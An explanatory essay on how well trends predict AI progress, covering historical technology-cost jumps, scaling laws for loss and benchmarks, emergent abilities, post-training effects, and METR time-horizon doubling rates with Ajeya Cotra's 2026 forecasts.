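A trend can also slow down but keep its name. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes how the doubling time for components on a chip lengthened from one year to eighteen months and then to two years. Doubling every year gives a 1,024-fold increase over a decade, compared with 32-fold for doubling every two years. The article adds that many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and levels off as the technology matures. Early data often cannot show where the levelling off will begin.

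### What the historical rates leave out

The cost studies probably make technology look more predictable than it is. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, and a technology that failed early leaves no such record. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They chose which to remove by looking at each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

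AI Impacts' sample has the opposite bias, because the researchers searched for jumps. They call their result a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound covers a trend's whole recorded history, so it does not directly give the chance of a jump in a given decade. On average, a trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years. But nine of the ten events that caused these jumps happened between 1858 and 1987, and the other was the building of an Egyptian pyramid. The modern rate may be much higher than the long-run average, although better records could explain part of the difference.

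Whether a technology jumped off its trend can depend on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive power per kilogram, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that building one more early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars. Both figures are rough, and the TNT figure excludes the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they work hard to find every small improvement.

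The results are consistent with this explanation. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. But people may also have found it easier to suggest jumps in features that anyone can see and measure. For AI, the explanation implies that a sudden rise on one narrow benchmark is weak evidence of a jump in overall usefulness.

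The size of a jump can also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fits this acceleration.

It is also unclear whether AI belongs with these technologies. About three-quarters of Farmer and Lafond's 53 are chemicals and metals, and a tonne of aluminium is much the same product from one decade to the next. AI has no unit of output that stable. It has also been improving faster than anything in their data. The natural log of a time horizon that doubles every seven months rises by 1.19 a year, while the log of the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year. If the link between faster improvement and larger shocks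 extended that far, a typical yearly shock to AI's trend would be a factor of about 2.5. But that link was found in cost data and may not hold for task lengths.

AI Impacts included two AI trends, and neither jumped more than ten years ahead. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that AlexNet, a neural network, won in 2012. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the researchers had only two earlier years of data to establish a trend.

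A ten-year threshold is also very hard to meet in a field that moves this fast. If time horizons double every seven months, a jump worth ten years of progress would multiply them by about 145,000, so a thousandfold jump would fall well short.

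## Do scaling laws tell us what the next model will be able to do?

Training loss is the closest thing AI has to a stable unit of output, and developers can forecast it well enough to plan very expensive training runs around the forecasts. It is much harder to forecast what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

### The formula for training loss

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They fitted the final losses with the formula

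L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With these values, multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides A/N^α by about 2.2 (10^0.34) and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

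DeepMind then used its results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.937

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so Chinchilla needed about as much as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. The loss formula gives about 1.937 for Chinchilla and 1.993 for Gopher. At those losses, Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14.4% (e^−1.937), and Gopher gives it about 13.6%.

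Despite that seemingly small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The gains varied widely by subject. Chinchilla did 18 points better in conceptual physics but worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and econometrics. Some of these differences may be noise, but the formula has no terms for individual subjects, so nobody could have used it to predict which ones would improve.

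### How reliable is the formula?

Researchers have had to correct even the laws for loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this approach, training very large models on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, which meant that developers had trained the largest models of the time on far too little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the mistake to Kaplan's use of training runs that had not converged.

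The Chinchilla formula also had problems. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The new constants were noticeably different, including 1.82 for E. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The same error made the reported confidence intervals far too narrow. DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them, and it had probably done fewer than 500.

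The difference between the two sets of constants matters more the further a forecast extrapolates. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training text, and so a hundred times its compute, the published constants predict a loss of about 1.81 and the refitted ones predict 1.89. The published prediction is slightly below the lowest loss the refitted formula can give for any model, however large.

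The two forecasts differ by only 4%, but small errors in loss can matter a lot when predicting abilities. The losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 3%, and Chinchilla scored seven points higher on MMLU.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula forecasts. The formula describes DeepMind's full dataset well, but when it is fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicts the larger ones less well, and the errors grow with the gap in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curve in their data where their method assumed a straight line, and left it for later work.

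A forecaster must also guess how the developer will divide compute between model size and training text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that, at Chinchilla's level of compute, the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while their own constants imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. Both ratios apply only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, developers train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

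### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, forecast some of GPT-4's results before it finished training the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how staff fitted a simpler law,

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. They fitted it to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of its early results, and the final loss came out very close to it. OpenAI measured this loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data.

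OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to an ability: GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one the report plots, was very accurate. OpenAI says the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

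This is good evidence because OpenAI recorded the predictions before training ended. But very low pass rates are hard to measure, so the method covers only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts. It predicts how reliably a large model will do something that much smaller models can already do occasionally. It doesn't predict performance on problems that the small models never solve, which are the ones that matter for predicting a new ability.

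The report also describes a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, so extrapolation would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but it did much better. GPT-4 also scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI's account of its predictions includes no forecast for any exam.

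### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

A year earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models' overall loss is highly predictable but their specific abilities are not. They compared this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any single day. Each task is a tiny part of everything a model can write about, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss falls smoothly.

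A clear example is adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have seen almost no improvement to extrapolate from. Similarly, all versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the full model scored 60%.

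Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask a model to do. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, soon found ways to make it discuss any subject. A model may therefore have an ability for some time before anyone thinks to test for it. A better scaling law would not have prevented the surprise in that case, because the surprise comes from gaps in testing.

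"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also argues that predictable loss leads companies to build larger models by making the investment less risky. Because specific abilities are unpredictable, the companies then release these models without knowing everything they can do.

### From loss to a multiple-choice score

A multiple-choice test should be one of the easier things to predict, since the model only has to pick one of a few given answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, worked out where the predictability goes. They followed the calculation from something very like training loss to a final score:

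1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could possibly write next. The calculation starts with the logarithm of this probability. Training loss uses the same kind of logarithm, but averages it over a huge amount of text.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct answer's share, ignoring everything else that the model might have written.
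4. The model gets the question right if the correct answer has a larger share than every other option.

The researchers tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how consistently the result of each step rose with compute, where a correlation of 1 means that more compute always gave a higher value. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. Undoing the logarithm did not change the correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. After the division in step 3, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the right-or-wrong marking in step 4 weakened the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

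Most of the predictability is lost in step 3, because that step brings the probabilities of the wrong answers into the calculation. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the three wrong answers 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The remaining 96% goes to text that is not among the options. The correct answer has half of the total for the four options, so the model gets the question right. A larger model, which is better at predicting what an answer looks like, might give the correct answer 10% and the wrong ones 15%, 3% and 2%. The correct answer is now five times as probable, but its share of the total has fallen to a third, and the model gets the question wrong because one of the wrong answers is more probable.

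Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. The result also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong answers. If the correct answer has 40%, the model is right when the other three have 20% each, and wrong when one of them has all of the remaining 60%. A forecaster therefore needs to predict the probability of each wrong answer to each question.

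Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because whether the model's answer is marked correct depends on whether any one wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one, and an average over all the wrong answers hides this. However, they cite evidence that combining dozens of benchmarks gives clearer trends. This fits the comparison to the weather, but it helps only people who want to know about overall performance.

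### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper argues that, by this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Three-digit addition is a typical example.

Rylan Schaeffer and other colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. Suppose that a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the model has to get every token right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^20:

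| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

The model improves steadily in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column it seems unable to do the task and then seems to learn it suddenly. A small test makes this worse. When the left-hand column is at 0.70, a test with 100 questions would most likely record no correct answers, and a researcher might conclude that the model completely lacked the ability. A score that gave credit for each correct token would have shown the improvement all along.

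This also suggests why OpenAI forecast the logarithm of the pass rate. The logarithm of p^20 is 20 times the logarithm of p, so a smooth trend in p gives a smooth trend in the logarithm of p^20. With enough attempts, researchers can measure a small model's very low success rate and extrapolate from it.

The argument explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly, but the jump still matters. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, so its user cares about the right-hand column. A forecaster who knows that p is rising smoothly still has to predict it very accurately. With 200 tokens instead of 20, the chance of a correct answer is about 2% if p is 0.98, 13% if it is 0.99 and 37% if it is 0.995. An error of half a percentage point in p can therefore change the predicted success rate almost threefold.

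It is also a simplification, because real errors are not independent. One wrong step in a calculation often causes others, and a model may sometimes correct its own errors.

Smoother measures don't always make abilities predictable either. The Brier score gives partial credit for probabilities, so it should be smoother than counting right and wrong answers. But in their 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did not restore the lost correlation with compute, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. They also mention work suggesting that some abilities become predictable only once the training loss falls below a certain level. Other researchers have found tasks that remain "stubbornly emergent" even under different measures.

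*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows that it grew gradually. The answer depends mostly on how "emergent" is defined. Researchers can use the finer measure to predict an apparent jump in ability only if they choose it and test it on small models before the large model arrives. If they find the measure afterwards, they can only use it to explain the jump.

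### How many tasks follow a simple trend?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often a simple scaling law holds across 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 tasks (39%), performance lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, so researchers could extend the line to larger models. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to predict or showed no trend.

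Small changes in method could also change the trend. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure all their losses on the same sample. When that sample was web text, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner on a reading task called CoQA, as loss fell, than models trained on another. The order reversed when the sample was computer code, even though the models' abilities were the same.

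Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both tested, and found that three showed different trends in the two groups' results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance rose and fell as scale increased in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups' methods differed in several details, including the number of answers the model could choose from.

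The 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and fairly small models, so it is not the chance that a company could predict a given ability of its next model. As an estimate of that chance, it may be too pessimistic. BoolQ, one of the three tasks, showed no trend in one group's results because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. Companies with much larger models can measure more of the curve. The figure may also be too optimistic, because all 46 tasks were established tests that researchers already knew how to score, and many of the abilities people most want to predict have no such test.

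A forecast's accuracy also depends on how far ahead the forecaster looks. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The forecasts were useful only when the largest of these models used at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's compute, and even then the relative error stayed at around 10%. OpenAI made a useful forecast from models with a thousandth of the target model's compute, but it could train those smaller models specifically for this purpose and choose which problems to include.

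### Better forecasts, and what they need

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network, NeuNeu, instead of a simple formula to forecast benchmark scores. NeuNeu learned from 144 training runs of other models, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. It forecasts a new run's later scores from those in the first 20% of the run and the model's loss on each of 256,000 tokens. An ordinary scaling law averages those losses into one number, and so discards information about which kinds of text the model predicts poorly.

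NeuNeu's forecasts for the remaining 80% of each run were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The usual formula, an S-shaped curve fitted to each task, was off by 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as an input. NeuNeu was also more accurate than the formula on models up to 12 times larger than any in its training data. Its uncertainty estimates were good, with 80% intervals that contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

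Only about a tenth of the improvement came from the separate token losses. The rest came from letting the network learn from how scores had changed earlier in each run. NeuNeu is therefore of limited use for predicting what the next model will be able to do, because the developer must first complete a fifth of the training. It was also tested only on tasks with fixed answers. Within those limits it is useful. When NeuNeu predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve and 50% for a coin toss.

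Another approach is to learn more from very small models, which take so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws for loss hold even for models with 4 million parameters, if researchers choose the training settings well, such as how far the parameters move at each step. Many researchers had concluded that the laws do not hold for such small models. The team could not find a law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but they could see one with 64 and estimate it accurately with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. For models with 134 million parameters, 28.1% of settings gave close to the best loss, compared with 7.9% for those with 4 million.

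The law's forecasts were accurate for models about ten times larger than the ones used to fit it. For larger models than that, estimates from different random samples of the same experiments diverged. They differed mostly in the loss that no amount of compute can remove, which is also where the two versions of the Chinchilla formula differ. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against choosing between two designs by extending their curves a long way.

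More interestingly, they suggest that researchers often don't need to predict abilities at all. Earlier work had found that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when nobody knows beforehand what those abilities will be. So a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding abilities with less compute. The team tested this on a choice about the internal layout of language models that had taken the field nearly three years to settle, and their small experiments favoured the option that is now standard.

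Scaling lets developers improve models without knowing what the new models will be able to do, which is a good reason to expect both steady improvement and continued surprises. But scaling laws fail when the training data change, and developers often change the data between model generations.

### Why a fitted curve cannot reveal a later break

All these methods assume that the pattern in the data continues. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed *broken neural scaling laws* in 2023 to describe cases where it does not. Their formula lets a curve follow one power law up to some point and then bend into another. A simplified version for a model's error rate is

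error = x^(−0.1) × (1 + x/d)^(−0.4)

where x is compute, measured in multiples of the smallest run, and d is the place where the break occurs. Far below d, the expression in the second bracket is almost exactly 1, and only the slow improvement of x^(−0.1) is visible. Far above d, the error falls much faster.

Suppose d is one million and the largest run so far has x = 1,000. The formula gives an error of 50.10%, while a curve with no break gives 50.12%. No benchmark is precise enough to tell these apart. At x = 100 million, the curve with no break predicts an error of 15.8%, but the true figure is 2.5%. The early data are equally consistent with a break at one million, a break at one billion and no break at all. More data at the same scale would not help much. Neither would a more flexible formula, because there would still be nothing from which to estimate d.

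According to Lourie and colleagues, a structural break means that the function describing one part of the curve does not apply to the rest. The reversal on Hindsight Neglect is a real example. After a break, a formula like Caballero's can describe what happened very well without having predicted it. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, such a formula's errors were around four times larger for unfamiliar model families than for new runs of familiar ones, even though it too received the true future loss.

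A forecaster needs information from outside the curve to predict a break. One possible source is a smoother measure of the same ability, which might start to move earlier, as in the example with 20 tokens. Another is a theory of why the law holds, which could also show where it should stop, as the physics of leaking current eventually did for processor clock speeds. Nobody has such a theory for most of the tasks in these studies.

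### Training after pretraining

The scaling laws described so far apply to *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Developers then train the model further, which is called *post-training*. They may show it examples of good answers, reward it for answers that people prefer, or reward it for solving problems. Post-training can greatly change what a model does without changing the pretraining compute.

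Post-training did not seem to matter much for GPT-4, at least on exams. OpenAI reported that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human preferences. It is no longer safe to assume that post-training makes so little difference. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) compared models before and after post-training on six benchmarks. Pretrained models were already close to the best post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mostly tests knowledge, but they were far below the best scores on difficult mathematics and instruction following.

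Zhang and colleagues forecast the benchmark scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores for thousands of post-trained open models, fitted a curve meant to sit above 98% of the scores from one period, and checked it against scores from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. This out-of-sample test suggests that the highest scores developers could reach with a given amount of compute were fairly stable on those four benchmarks.

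But to avoid extrapolating, the researchers compared old and new models only over the range of compute that both groups covered. Their result therefore doesn't cover a company about to train its largest model yet. Knowing a model's compute also improved the predictions less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the curve's error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a baseline that ignored compute and used the same limit for every model.

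Mathematics was the main exception to the stable pattern. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on a set of hard competition problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to only 52%. The comparison holds the number of parameters fixed but not the amount of training text, so part of each rise may come from longer pretraining. Some may also come from training on material that resembles the test. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in frontier models' results on a 2025 mathematics competition, but could not rule out a modest effect.

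A forecaster who could predict pretraining loss perfectly could still have missed most of this improvement in mathematics. They would also have needed to know how well new post-training methods would work, and some of those methods did not exist when the first models in the data came out. Trends in scores over calendar time at least include the effect of such methods, because they are based on the best models' scores, however those were achieved.

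## Do trends in task length and benchmark scores keep holding?

The best-known AI trend over calendar time is the growth of METR's time horizons. The trend has held in the sense that growth has been roughly exponential since 2019, but the rate has changed, and METR is finding the horizons harder to measure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR gets from individual tasks to a horizon:

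1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that checks the result. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, which range from looking up a fact to writing a function or training a small model.
2. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of tasks METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.
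3. Each AI attempts the tasks several times without help, and METR records how often it succeeds. The time the AI takes doesn't count.
4. For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the task length, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for a more capable AI, and β describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

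METR then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. The four steps above don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The curve through those two points has a β of about 0.41. It predicts that Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour and a 30% chance of completing one that takes 20 hours.

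These percentages mostly reflect how many tasks an AI can do, and much less its luck on each attempt. Nguyen and Fithian compared repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task. If the attempts were independent, METR's curves would imply the same result every time in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. So at its 50% horizon, an AI tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others of the same length. Someone trying to predict a next step needs to know which tasks are which, and the horizon does not show this.

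### Seven months, 89 days, 3.6 months

METR first reported in March 2025 that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it released a new version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, with more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. The new version left the estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 at 196 days, but shortened the estimate from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

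The models had not changed between the two versions, but the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

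METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. This is about the same as the 109 days estimated from the original tasks for models since 2024.

The choice between these rates matters a great deal even over a short period. Suppose that the best horizon is five hours, as it was in November 2025, and a forecaster wants to know what it will be 13 months later, at the end of 2026:

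| Doubling time | Horizon after 13 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months (original trend, 2019–2025) | 18 hours |
| 131 days (Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023) | 41 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 61 hours |
| 89 days (Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024) | about 110 hours |

All four rates come from the same organisation and much the same method, yet the highest forecast is six times the lowest. Each rate is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts from 27 to 65 hours. A short record leaves the forecaster unsure of the rate, as with Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs.

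### The change of slope in 2024

The faster rates are all based on recent models, many of which are *reasoning models*. Developers train these with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems, and they learn to work through a problem at length before answering. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several models. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. The horizon therefore doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, and every 3.7 months between o1 and GPT-5.

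Two intervals between three models are weak evidence, but a different measure also suggests a change. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item-response theory, a technique from exam design that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

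An index built from many benchmarks depends less on any single set of tasks, but its points have no everyday meaning. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested.

Scaling laws for training loss would not have shown the change. OpenAI released figures on the pretraining loss of its own models, which Zvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl likewise wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, in October 2025, that recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs. The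 best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% in under a year.

The change of slope is easier to see now than it was at the time, when a forecaster also had to judge whether it would last. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, horizons are twice as long as the old trend predicts after seven and a half months, and four times as long after 15. METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from about half its estimate to a little over twice that estimate. A forecaster who started counting from o1 could therefore not have learned much about the change from any single model before the second half of 2025.

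Several models together are more informative. In its first report, METR noted that the rate might have been faster since 2024, but it had data on only a handful of models. On the original tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which overlaps heavily with the 162 to 223 days for the whole period. With the new tasks, it dropped to 107 to 161 days, just below the older range for the whole period. By this test, good statistical evidence of a change came about a year after o1, and it depended partly on which tasks METR had added.

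In the meantime, some evidence pointed the other way. tdo (2025) started an online discussion of GPT-5's results in *tdko's Shortform*, where one commenter noted that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 20 for the best earlier models. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which progress keeps accelerating, had predicted 4 hours by the end of 2025, and the commenter thought GPT-5 was strong evidence against it. The prediction was too high for 2025, since Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes in November. But Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached 4 hours in early 2026.

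Even a forecaster who was sure of the faster rate had to decide whether it would continue. There was a reasonable case that it would not, because developers had been using little compute for reinforcement learning and could increase that amount very quickly only until it took up a large share of their total. METR's data could not settle the question. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss fitted four models to the horizons from Time Horizon 1.1. All four matched the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

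The same difficulty came up in 2026. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate had not changed. When Anthropic's unreleased models were included, it looked more as if the rate itself had nearly doubled.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for the year. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. She calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent rate might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40.

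Going from 5 hours to 24 in 13 months requires task length to double every 5.7 months, and reaching 40 hours requires it to double every 4.3 months. She therefore gave less than a 20% chance to a doubling time as short as the 3.6 months that METR later reported.

Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured at all.

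The new measurement did not justify this revision on its own. A task length of 5 hours would grow to 6.4 hours in two and a half months if it doubled every seven months, and to 8.1 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with both. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, and she gave other reasons for the revision. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, and four of those reliably. Other AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

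The new forecast depended heavily on its starting point. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months, close to the recent rate. But with a 3.6-month doubling time, the December figure would be only about 36 hours if the true figure in February was at the bottom of METR's interval, and about 450 hours if it was at the top.

Cotra also saw a reason growth might speed up. An hour-long task, such as finding one bug, is almost impossible to divide among several people because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller pieces. If AI agents can do any 80-hour task, and can also divide larger projects into such tasks and assign them, they might handle projects of almost any size. Their time horizon would then rise sharply without much improvement in what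 they can do in a week. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

Later measurements support Cotra's first forecast better than one might expect. METR's original series ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports the model's horizon as roughly 16 hours, already above Cotra's 20th percentile with more than half the year left. Naam also describes a later estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd, who converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths and got 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available.

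Todd's figure is probably a 50% horizon. If so, it falls between Cotra's original median and her 80th percentile, and her revised guess of over 100 hours looks too high. But his conversion assumes that the relationship between the index and task length continues beyond the tasks METR used to establish it. His figure is therefore another extrapolation, and weak evidence for judging a forecast.

### Running out of hard tasks

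The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes, which set a lower bound, and some that it usually fails, which set an upper bound.

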